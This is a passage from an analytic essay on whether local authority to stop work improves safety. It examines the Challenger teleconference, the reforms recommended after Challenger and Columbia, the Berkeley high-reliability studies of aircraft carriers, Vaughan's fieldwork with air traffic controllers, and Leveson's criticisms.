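The review shows that safety researchers in many fields find the idea useful, but not how common the process is, because it covered only papers about that process. Most of the papers discussed concepts or reinterpreted existing accident reports, and the reviewers did not grade their quality. The reviewers call their own model preliminary and untested, and recommend experiments in which people judge invented scenarios that differ in one factor at a time. Such an experiment could vary who has the authority to stop the work, to test whether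 people who have it get used to danger more slowly.

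## Would local authority have stopped the Challenger launch?

On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites spent more than two hours discussing by telephone whether the cold would stop Challenger's seals from working. The engineers warned against launching, NASA's managers attacked the warning, the engineers' own company withdrew it, and NASA accepted the company's new advice. Many summaries say, less exactly, that NASA overruled the engineers. The difference matters here because, for part of that evening, the people closest to the boosters had in effect stopped the launch.

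### The afternoon of 27 January

NASA postponed the launch at 12:36 p.m. because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected a very cold night. At about one o'clock, a Marshall manager asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the temperature, given what it had said after flight 51-C a year earlier. According to the Presidential Commission's chronology, this question set off everything that followed, so the first prompt came from NASA, the customer. The question reached Robert Ebeling in Utah, and he called together Roger Boisjoly and other engineers. Ebeling recalled that they were "very adamant" because the forecast temperature was far below anything in their data.

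Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald learned that the forecast was 22°F (−6°C) at about 6 a.m. and 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. He told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

In a short first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol said it thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, took this as advice to delay and suggested that his superior, Stanley Reinartz, warn Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Reinartz had listened to the same call but thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed looking into, and he did not tell Aldrich.

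Thiokol's engineers then had about three hours to prepare. Vaughan explains that they set this deadline themselves, because the ground crew would begin fuelling at 12:30 a.m. and a decision before then would save NASA the expense of draining the tank again. The engineers divided up the charts and faxed each one as they finished it, without checking the whole set together. Some were writing the recommendation before they had seen their colleagues' data.

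### The case against launching

The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 14 people at Thiokol in Utah, 15 at Marshall in Alabama and five at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. They could hear but not see one another. NASA often held teleconferences, but Vaughan writes that it had never before used one to decide whether to launch, and that engineers had never before made a no-launch recommendation on the eve of a flight.

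Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the seals because cold rubber is harder. He compared pushing it into the gap to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Bench tests suggested that the secondary ring could still act as a backup during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds the joint was opening, and a good seal became less likely. Boisjoly feared that a cold primary ring would take so long to seat that, if it then failed, the backup would no longer work.

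His main evidence was flight 51-C, which had launched with its rings at 53°F (12°C). Afterwards he had found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints, in arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the circumference. Lund presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch until the rings were at least 53°F.

Thiokol's evidence also included two facts that weakened its case against launching. Gas had got past the rings on flight 61-A, which launched at 75°F (24°C), and in laboratory tests the rings had held at 30°F (−1°C). Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and that the damage on the colder one was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". The laboratory tests were less reassuring than they sounded because they used a full-sized ring and groove but not a real joint.

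Comparing two damaged flights was a poor way to find out whether temperature mattered, because it left out the undamaged ones. The Commission later compared all 24 flights and found that the four coldest were all among the seven with heat damage to a field joint. If temperature made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.3%. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm flights after seeing the results.

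Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, for his formal recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Mulloy answered that nothing in the new data changed the accepted reasons for flying. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but that he would not launch if the contractor opposed it.

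Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. He believed only the people with him at Kennedy heard this remark.

### The reversal

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for half an hour. Mulloy later insisted that NASA had not told the company to reconsider. But Lund remembered that Marshall, Thiokol's customer, had rejected the company's reasoning and asked it to consider some other thoughts, which was a fairly clear hint to reconsider.

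Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. About ten engineers were present, but by Boisjoly's account only he and Arnold Thompson, who supervised work on the rocket cases, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Each gave up when he felt nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

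Four managers made the final decision: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran the company's space division. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary did not. But Marshall had officially stopped counting on the secondary ring as a backup in 1982.

Meanwhile, the people at Marshall and Kennedy thought the launch was off. Vaughan found that Marshall's top decision-maker on the call was listing the people he would need to phone to cancel it. At Kennedy, McDonald was arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He said he could see why they disputed the 53°F limit, but not how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F (4°C), which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for.

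When Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m., Kilminster said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that the company now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone had further comments, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly felt "badly defeated", but he believed that managers were entitled to decide after hearing an engineer. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

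After the call ended, McDonald tried again to stop the launch. He said he would cancel it because of the cold seals, the ice on the pad and the rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, and that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched. The others told him that this was not his concern but that they would pass on his points as advice.

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of the rough seas, and Aldrich decided to go ahead anyway. Neither Mulloy nor Reinartz mentioned the argument about the seals.

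The table combines the Commission's testimony with Vaughan's account of who knew what by the next morning.

| People | What they knew |
|---|---|
| Thiokol in Utah (14) | Some engineers still opposed the launch. They did not know that Marshall had expected to cancel it. |
| Marshall in Alabama (15) | Thiokol had advised against launching and then changed its mind. They had not heard the private argument. |
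| Kennedy in Florida (5) | The same as Marshall, and also that McDonald still objected. |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had wanted a 53°F limit, but the company now recommended launching. |
| Aldrich; Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight; Gene Thomas, the launch director; Richard Smith, director of Kennedy | Nothing about the dispute. |

Vaughan writes that people in Florida did not know the engineers in Utah still opposed the launch. That may be true, but Mulloy and Reinartz had good reason to ask, because they had just heard Thiokol's own booster director say that he would cancel it.

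### Would a veto have been enough?

The events of the evening partly support people who conclude that the engineers needed a veto, because an informal veto already existed and was working. Hardy would not launch against the contractor's advice, and until 11 p.m. that advice was not to launch. But the veto belonged to Thiokol as a company, so four managers could give it up without the engineers' consent.

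The outcome would have depended heavily on who held a veto. If Boisjoly and Thompson had each held one, Challenger would almost certainly not have launched that morning. A veto held by the head of engineering would have failed, because that was Lund, who agreed to the launch. A vote among the engineers might have gone either way. Vaughan reports that some of them favoured launching, and that all but two thought their analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade the managers. Boisjoly testified that he never heard an engineer speak in favour of launching. Both accounts can be true if the engineers who favoured it kept quiet.

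A formal veto would also have kept silence from counting as consent. Reinartz put his question to 34 people at once, and he could take silence as agreement. If the launch had required Boisjoly's consent, someone would have had to ask him by name.

The usual objection to vetoes is that people will use them too often. The record here is mildly encouraging, since by Vaughan's account the engineers had not advised against a launch at this stage on any of the previous 24 flights. They might have objected more often if they had been able to stop a launch, or less often if they were personally blamed for delays.

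### The engineers had approved the earlier flights

A more sceptical view is that local authority had failed long before that evening, because the same engineers had recommended flying with damaged seals for years. On 9 January Kilminster had certified Challenger's boosters as ready without mentioning the seals. Boisjoly's main chart, unchanged from a presentation in Washington the previous summer, listed reasons to keep flying as well as concerns. When Mulloy defended the launch, he was largely repeating what Thiokol had told him in earlier reviews.

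Even the 53°F limit reflected the old way of thinking. It was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown and returned, and that flight had suffered the worst blow-by so far. Thiokol had not calculated that the joint was safe at that temperature. A veto based on this limit would have stopped the launch on 28 January, but the engineers would presumably have approved a later launch at 55°F with the same joint.

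This is a serious objection to leaving the whole decision to local engineers, but a weaker one to letting them stop a launch. The damage had built up gradually, whereas the forecast for 28 January was 27 degrees colder than anything they had flown in, and the engineers recognised the danger within an hour or so of discussing it. It seems that a group can get used to a problem that worsens slowly and still respond well to a sudden change. If so, letting local engineers stop a launch would help with sudden dangers but do little about gradual ones.

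### Would senior officials have stopped it?

The Presidential Commission put most weight on the failure to report upwards. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems and solve them internally. Reinartz agreed that the decision not to take the matter to Aldrich was his. Mulloy said that the issue belonged at his level, that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it, and that launching broke no launch rule. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, replied that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

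Several officials said the information would have changed their minds. Thomas told the Commission that he would not have launched if he had been told of a 53°F limit. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

It is easy to say this after a disaster, but what Lucas did at the time suggests otherwise. At about 5 a.m. he learned that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53°F. He also saw Kilminster's fax and heard that everyone now agreed. He passed none of this on to Aldrich or Moore. If Mulloy had phoned Aldrich with the same message, Aldrich might have let the launch go ahead, just as headquarters had let flights continue after the August 1985 briefing.

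A better test came that same morning, when Aldrich did hear directly from a different contractor about a different danger. Ice had formed all over the launch tower, and engineers at Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, could not predict where it would go when the engines lit. Rocco Petrone, head of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew the company thought it unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them told Aldrich that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's own engineers had calculated that the ice would miss the shuttle. Aldrich noted that Rockwell had not insisted on a delay, and he went ahead with the launch.

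The ice played no part in the accident, and the Commission agreed with Aldrich that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous. But it also called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable. The people who were worried had got a warning to the top of the programme in time, in their own words, and it did not stop the launch. So better reporting might have saved Challenger, but the Commission was probably too confident that it would have.

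Some useful information never reached a manager. An ice crew inspecting the pad that morning measured about 25°F (−4°C) on the left booster and about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right one, where the joint later failed. The crew did not report these readings, because no launch rule set a limit for surface temperature. This local knowledge would have alarmed Boisjoly, but the crew had no reason to think it mattered.

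### How much proof should a stop require?

Before a normal launch, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly told the Commission that this time the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund also said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and admitted that he had not noticed the change until days later. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, described a similar reversal over the ice. NASA normally asked him to prove that it was safe to launch, and this time he had told NASA that he could not.

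Nobody could have met the standard of proof Lund described. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that if Boisjoly had proved that cold seals would fail, the launch would have shown him wrong, because five of the joints held.

Some simple arithmetic shows why that standard was unreasonable. Suppose that launching now instead of waiting adds a probability *q* of losing the shuttle, that the loss would cost *L*, and that the delay would cost *D*. Waiting is the better choice whenever

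*q* × *L* > *D*, or equivalently *q* > *D* / *L*.

If NASA considered losing a shuttle and its crew a thousand times worse than a day's delay, then an extra risk of more than one in a thousand justified waiting. Thiokol's managers instead asked whether they could show that the motor would not work, which amounts to requiring near-certainty of failure before delaying. Boisjoly could not give a figure for the probability of failure, but he had a physical reason to think that the cold had increased it, and he had no data from flights anywhere near the temperature forecast for the launch.

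Vaughan's explanation differs slightly from Boisjoly's. In her account, people applied NASA's usual rules, which called for numbers and hard questioning of every engineering argument, and nobody deliberately reversed the burden of proof. Those rules improve safety when someone argues for a launch, because a weak argument keeps the shuttle on the ground, but they reduce it when someone argues against a launch, because the shuttle flies if the argument is weak. She concludes that a "go" decision needed quantitative evidence, but that engineers' concerns and hunches should have been enough for a "no". Hardy's testimony fits her account, since he thought the discussion was much like those before many earlier flights.

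Specialists in the part concerned had explained how it might fail in conditions outside anything they had tested in flight. This was more than a hunch, and the difference matters because a shuttle has millions of parts and might never launch if any hunch could stop it. Mulloy did have a point about the 53°F limit, because as a permanent rule it would have complicated every winter launch. But he could have treated that as a separate question, since the launch could wait for a warmer day without anyone settling the limit for all future flights that night.

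This explanation accounts for more of what happened than the others do. It explains why competent engineers lost an argument in which they were right, why Lund changed his position without any new data, and why the warning about ice also failed to stop the launch, even though it reached a senior official. If the engineers had held a veto but still felt obliged to prove that the seals would fail, most of them might not have used it.

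Vaughan also suggests that, when so little was certain, a cooperative and democratic meeting in which everyone tried to make sense of the data together might have ended differently. People at the other sites had useful information and opinions, but they kept quiet because of their rank and the rules about who could speak, so the engineers in Utah never learned that they had supporters elsewhere. Hardy also misunderstood a remark McDonald made just before Thiokol muted its line. McDonald asked Kilminster to consider a point Hardy had made about the secondary ring, and Hardy took this as support for launching.

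An open discussion might well have revealed that support, and someone might have thought to ask about the undamaged flights. NASA would still have needed a default in case people disagreed at midnight, and the arithmetic above suggests that it should have been to wait. Vaughan offers the idea only as a possibility, and nobody can test it.

### What the Commission recommended

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". But the Commission's main structural proposals moved authority upwards rather than giving those engineers more power.

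The Presidential Commission found that managers such as Mulloy, who were each responsible for one part of the shuttle, felt more accountable to their own space centre than to the shuttle programme. It also found that money and vital information often bypassed the programme manager, and recommended putting all shuttle work and funding clearly under that manager's authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blames Shuttle Disaster on Poor Design, Management* summarised this as centralising authority in Washington. The Commission also wanted more astronauts in management, a safety panel to advise the programme manager, and a launch rate that NASA had the resources to sustain.

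The Presidential Commission was especially critical of NASA's safety staff, whom no witness had mentioned in many hours of testimony. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. A representative would have been in a weak position anyway, because Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the science and engineering director, whose deputy was Hardy. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his staff worked on shuttle safety, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth. The Commission also found that in 1983 NASA had stopped requiring Marshall and the other centres to report most safety problems to the programme manager. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center had proposed the change to streamline the system.

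The Commission therefore recommended a new safety office, independent of the programmes it checked. Its head would report directly to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA reported in *Implementation of the Recommendations* that it had made major changes to the shuttle's management and streamlined its reporting channels.

### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over the western United States as it returned from orbit, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and struck the wing. As with the O-rings, engineers had seen this kind of damage on earlier flights and had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

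The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's 1986 safety office had never met the Presidential Commission's intent, because its head lacked direct authority and safety staff still depended for money on the programmes and centres they were supposed to check. A government audit had pointed out the funding problem in 1990, but NASA had not fixed it.

A finding by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board suggests that local authority depends on more than having the right rule. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that the agency did not work that way in practice. After the foam strike, the Debris Assessment Team studied the possible damage. The board thought that the team was well led and had the right experts, but that its role was unclear and it had little direct contact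 with the managers running the mission. Columbia was already in orbit by then, so the power to stop a launch was no longer useful, and the team needed managers who would act on its work.

The foam also shows that engineers can't be relied on to raise an alarm once damage becomes familiar. Before Challenger, engineers wrote a series of increasingly worried memos, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing similar about the foam. The board said that both accidents grew out of the same pattern of decisions. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the board's report herself, so it is better read as her own application of her theory to a second case than as independent support for it.

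The board's main structural remedy was an independent technical authority. According to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now, this authority would have complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them, while an independent safety organisation would have authority over safety staff at every level. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, explained why in a news report by Graham Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under this arrangement, a manager in Mulloy's position could not have waived his own launch constraint six times in a row without persuading engineers who were not responsible for the schedule.

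The board also discussed a 2002 task force's proposal to require three "keys" for a launch, held by NASA, the main contractor and an independent safety group. Any of them could prevent a launch by withholding its key. The board did not think the scheme was perfect, but it agreed that an independent group should be able to halt launch preparations.

### Why both inquiries strengthened the centre

Two major investigations of NASA examined disasters that engineers' concerns had not prevented, and neither made local authority its main remedy. This counts against the simple claim that complex systems become safer when decisions move downwards. The investigators thought that the people doing the work, and their immediate managers, were too closely tied to the schedule and to their own earlier judgements to decide how much risk was acceptable.

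However, the inquiries recommended different things. The Presidential Commission wanted a stronger programme manager, which is centralisation in the ordinary sense. Seventeen years later, the Columbia board wanted to take technical requirements and waivers away from the programme altogether. It was less concerned with how senior the decision-makers were than with whether they also had a launch date to meet. An engineer working next to the hardware could be independent in this sense, while a senior official in Washington with a budget to defend might not be.

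Most of these reforms also concern the authority to start an operation or relax its limits, so they are compatible with a wide authority to stop. Requiring a third approval makes a launch harder to authorise without reducing an engineer's power to prevent it. On the evidence of 27 January, there was a good case for giving the engineers both the right to refuse and an independent body to appeal to.

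The inquiries also don't prove that independent oversight works. NASA never fully built the safety office that the Commission asked for, so we can't tell from the Columbia disaster what such an office would have achieved. The disaster does show that an agency short of money can let this kind of reform weaken over the years without deciding to abandon it. Independent experts would still depend on local knowledge. In January 1986, a safety official whose approval was required for launch would have needed the people in the room in Utah to explain how cold affects a rubber ring.

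## What do organisations that rarely fail do with authority?

Both NASA inquiries investigated accidents. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied organisations that did hazardous work every day but had very few serious accidents over a long period. They called these high-reliability organisations. On aircraft carriers in particular, they found that very junior people had the authority to make important decisions, even though the organisation was otherwise strict about rank.

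### The Berkeley studies

The group began with Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had once flown attack aircraft for the US Marines, Gene Rochlin, a physicist, and Karlene Roberts, a psychologist. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Some organisations running complex, tightly coupled technology seemed to be doing much better than Perrow's then-recent *Normal Accidents* implied, which was that they would sooner or later fail badly.

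*The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how the group chose its cases. The researchers first studied the US air traffic control system, the grid and power generation departments of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They picked these organisations because they had outstanding records and seemed unusually ready to doubt their own precautions. The researchers did not intend to test a large sample to see which organisations qualified, or to advise managers, although many companies and hospitals have since treated their findings as a recipe.

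The carrier visits are the best documented. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned in the ship's tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace of work allowed. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first, because researchers have to know roughly what is going on before they can write the questions. According to Bourrier, the group published little about how it worked at its other sites, so readers have less information for judging what it reported about controllers and power engineers.

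### Rank on the flight deck

On an aircraft carrier, planes take off and land in quick succession on a short runway, near live weapons and other planes that are refuelling with their engines running. Many of the crew are about twenty years old. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) write in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that they expected constant formal orders and salutes. They often saw these, but during flight operations people behaved as if the hierarchy were nearly flat.

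In the proper circumstances, even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck has "not only the authority but the obligation" to halt flying immediately, without asking a superior. Later writers usually describe this as a right to abort a landing. Officers may review and even criticise the sailor's judgement afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly praise one who was right. The rule exists because an accident on the deck can happen before a message has gone up the chain of command and back.

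Thiokol's engineers had felt obliged to prove the Challenger launch unsafe, but nobody asks the sailor to prove that an aircraft would have crashed.

The Berkeley group also described a more general pattern than the right to stop, called deference to expertise, in which decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. As Roberts summarises it, decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work but move to the people with the relevant expertise when the tempo rises or an emergency begins. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994) reports that the way people reached decisions on two carriers seemed to change often, and that men at even the lowest levels could make important ones. Dulac and colleagues cite a related rule from a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, that anyone who notices a problem owns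 it until they have solved it or someone who can solve it takes over.

Managers leave operational decisions to those close to the work, but they keep watching and step in only when they see something about to go wrong. Crew members also check one another. At least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees them. A young sailor's mistake therefore has a fair chance of being harmless, which makes it easier to trust young sailors with decisions.

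In planning, by contrast, the officers concerned settle the next day's flying largely by arguing and bargaining over how to balance the mission against training, maintenance, weapons and the handling of aircraft on deck. Nobody can decide freely, but the captain does not simply impose the plan either.

Deference to expertise differs from decentralised decision-making, because the person who knows most may be a sailor on the deck, a specialist elsewhere or a senior officer. On the night before the Challenger launch, authority moved away from expertise. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, writes that a Thiokol administrator who knew little about the technology took charge of the company's private discussion. But deference would have been harder to practise that night than on a carrier. An obstruction on a flight deck is obvious once someone points at it, whereas people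 who had worked on the boosters for years disagreed about what cold did to the seals. Deference offers little help when several people have a reasonable claim to be the expert.

### Weick's answer to Perrow

Weick argued in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987) that a system could be both centralised and decentralised, which Perrow had doubted. The organisation would centralise the premises of decisions and leave the decisions themselves to individuals. Premises are what people take for granted when they decide, such as what counts as a danger, which goal comes first and what their colleagues are likely to do next. An organisation can teach these through long training and a shared culture. People who have absorbed them can act alone, and their actions will still fit together because they reason from the same premises. The centre therefore has less need to issue orders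 during an emergency.

Suppose a sailor on an aircraft carrier sees smoke on the deck and signals for landings to stop. The pilot on approach, the officers in the tower and the crew handling fuel all know what the signal means and what each of them should do. The whole ship responds together to one sailor's local decision, without waiting for the captain.

Weick also thought that as technology grew more complex, the people running it had to be able to notice and interpret a wider range of problems. Better communication and sensible delegation would help, as would learning from imagined events, stories and simulations, because disasters in these organisations are too harmful to be an acceptable way to learn. Dulac and colleagues object that engineers already do this more rigorously when they analyse hazards, and that some serious accidents followed when organisations relied on looser methods.

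Weick answers part of Perrow's argument. He explains how people can coordinate quickly in a situation they have rehearsed, or one much like it. But Perrow was most worried about failures that combine in ways nobody has foreseen. In those cases a shared premise may be wrong, and if so, training will have given everyone the same mistaken idea.

Something like this happened at NASA and Thiokol, where engineers and managers shared mistaken premises about the seals, coordinated well on that basis and kept flying the shuttle. An organisation that relies on shared premises therefore also needs people who will question them.

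### What the arrangement depends on

Carriers have an unusual source of such people. About half a ship's officers leave each year, and almost the entire crew changes within about forty months. Rochlin and colleagues expected this turnover to be harmful and did see confusion and lost skills, but they also gave it much of the credit for the ships' performance. Almost everyone aboard is teaching one job while learning another. Young officers arrive with new ideas, long-serving chief petty officers defend the old ways, and together they re-examine even standard procedures. The researchers thought that a stable, unchallenging routine was a major threat to reliability because it made people complacent.

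That might help to explain what happened with the O-rings, since mostly the same engineers assessed the joint year after year. However, the other organisations in the study, air traffic control and the electricity utility, valued careful selection, stable teams and accumulated experience. So turnover can't be a general requirement for high reliability, and it may have helped the carriers mainly by forcing them to keep training.

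The studies suggest several conditions that make it safer to leave decisions to junior people.

- They train constantly. Much of what a sailor needs to know is in no manual, and schools on shore teach only the basics, so crews learn the rest at sea from people who have done the job.
- The technology is fairly stable. Carriers adopt new equipment when it clearly improves performance and otherwise keep what works. In the 1980s, operators of sophisticated radar still logged data with grease pencils.
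- People agree about goals. La Porte and Consolini reported that leaders gave priority to both safety and performance, and that nobody in the organisation was in doubt about it.
- They communicate all the time and by several routes. The carriers used twenty different communication devices, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice.
- They can report a problem or stop the work without being punished for an honest mistake.

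Firm limits matter as well. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy's written guidelines as a "book of historical errors". The guidelines forbid actions that have ended badly before but give little advice on how best to do the job, so crews must work that out for themselves.

Bourrier's own research suggests that local improvisation is sometimes a symptom of badly designed work. She compared several nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that workers at some plants often departed informally from procedure, while workers at others seldom did. She attributed the difference to how each plant had organised its work. If workers constantly have to adapt the rules, managers may need to change them, even if the workers adapt them skilfully.

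The goals condition is hard to copy. Under the group's original definition, an organisation qualified partly because the public would not let it continue if it failed. Air traffic control faces this pressure whatever its managers believe. A company whose customers and owners mainly want speed can announce that safety comes first, but it can't create the same outside pressure for itself.

One episode shows how much depends on training. Before a carrier deploys, its crew spends weeks at sea practising launches and landings at an increasing pace. To save money, the Navy cut this period by two weeks for one of the ships in the study, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They managed it, but the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The sailors presumably had the same right to stop flying as before, so that right did not make up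 for the lost practice. This is only an impression of one ship, but it is one of the few comparisons in the carrier research.

### Vaughan among the air traffic controllers

After studying Challenger, Vaughan wanted to examine an organisation that mostly got things right. She chose air traffic control and published the results as *Dead Reckoning* (2021), a navigator's term for working out a position by deduction. She did fieldwork in 2000, 2001, 2002 and autumn 2017 at four facilities that handed aircraft to one another: the control tower at Boston's airport, a radar facility for the middle altitudes, a high-altitude centre in New Hampshire and a small tower at Bedford, Massachusetts. She sat beside controllers and listened in as they worked. Three of the four facilities had handled the hijacked aircraft that struck the World Trade Center in September 2001.

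Air traffic control is standardised by design, and strict rules govern how controllers pass aircraft from one area to the next. But airspace differs from place to place, so when headquarters changed a rule or a piece of equipment nationwide, the change suited some facilities badly. Controllers there looked for ways to make it work locally, and improvised within the rules that kept aircraft apart.

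Controllers also had a limited power to refuse aircraft. A controller who could not safely accept another aircraft answered "unable", and the controller sending it had to hold it. This crowded the sender's airspace and could cause a queue in the area feeding into it. Refusals therefore led to arguments, which controllers had to settle quickly because the aircraft could not stop moving. Vaughan found that the organisation was hierarchical on paper, but in practice people at every level argued openly and worked out solutions together.

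Her most detailed example began in January 2004, when controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a new radar building to share with Boston's. Planners had spent years on it. The controllers were used to working elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms, and now they sat further apart in a large, bright one where they struggled to hear each other. Supervisors couldn't reach the radar screens quickly because the central ring of desks had only three openings. The two groups had different habits and levels of skill, and the first two Manchester controllers who trained on Boston's busier airspace failed.

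Managers, union representatives and controllers from both groups formed a team to fix this. The team split the central ring into two smaller ones with four exits each, and let Manchester controllers choose whether to stay on their own airspace or train for harder, better-paid work. Senior controllers then spent years teaching newcomers a common way of working, which fits Weick's idea that people need shared premises before they can coordinate without orders.

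The controllers were using an unusually strong form of the authority to adapt, and their situation was very different from that of a lone worker departing from procedure in a crisis. They belonged to a union, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration had given them a legal right to take part in designing and introducing new technology. The agency that employed them also provided time, money and architects.

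Vaughan compares the controllers with NASA's engineers. Congress kept both agencies short of money, and both worked to demanding schedules. In her account, NASA left its engineers with little power and had a second disaster, while the controllers had enough power to fix problems their headquarters had created. The comparison is useful, but the two groups differed in more than authority. Vaughan acknowledges that the shuttle was experimental, while airliners are standard machines. Controllers can also see trouble developing and correct it within minutes, whereas the booster engineers learned how the joint had behaved only after each shuttle flew. Local judgement may need quick, frequent feedback to be trustworthy. If so, giving NASA's engineers a controller's powers would have achieved less than Vaughan's comparison suggests.

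### Were these organisations easy cases?

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and three colleagues, is the fullest criticism of the Berkeley research. It argues that the organisations in that research were safe for reasons that most others cannot copy.

To begin with, their staff understood the technology very well. La Porte and Consolini wrote that they "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Leveson and colleagues reply that when knowledge is nearly complete, ordinary safety engineering can reduce risk fairly easily. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle, by contrast, flew at any given time with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, among a little over 4,000 parts whose failure could be critical. The Berkeley group's 1987 article, however, says that a carrier is so complex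 that nobody, on or off the ship, can know every task. Both descriptions could be accurate if each part of the work has someone who understands it well. But nobody at NASA or Thiokol reliably knew how a cold O-ring would behave in flight, so deferring to staff there could not have supplied that knowledge.

Leveson and colleagues add that air traffic control technology had stayed essentially the same for thirty years and that aircraft carriers had seen only a few major technological changes in about seventy-five. Vaughan's evidence weakens this point somewhat, because the controllers she studied coped with new automation, a new building and a staff shortage at once. But it took them years, and a company that releases new products every few months would not have that long.

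Leveson and colleagues also object that the systems were loosely coupled, although the Berkeley group believed otherwise. In peacetime, an aircraft that can't land on a carrier can usually circle or go elsewhere. The sailor who stops a landing therefore puts the system into a safer state and needs to know very little about the rest of it. Stopping a landing is less certain to be safer at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues mention pilots who broke off a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. They still want pilots to have that choice, but they think designers must first make it safe through better runways and procedures. Hospitals face a similar difficulty because withholding a treatment can also harm the patient.

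This is a strong argument against treating the sailor's authority as a model for every kind of decision. It is a weaker description of air traffic control, which seems more loosely coupled than a nuclear plant, but where a controller who refuses an aircraft can still create a queue two areas away.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that these organisations seldom had to choose between safety and output. Preventing collisions is the purpose of air traffic control, and a carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flying in bad weather without losing much. People face much harder choices in a war or at NASA. The contrast is real, but they exaggerate when they say that peacetime carriers had no conflicting goals. They point out in the same paper that carriers could reduce accidents by landing aircraft more slowly, and only in perfect weather with the most experienced pilots, but that this would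 interfere with training for combat. The Navy also faced a conflict between goals when it shortened one crew's training to save money.

The most damaging objection is that the researchers chose organisations with good records and then described what those organisations did. If nine out of ten safe organisations let junior staff stop the work, that is informative only if fewer than nine out of ten unsafe ones do the same, and a researcher who visits only safe ones can't know whether they do. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could halt an operation, so a researcher surveying written policies might have grouped NASA with the carriers.

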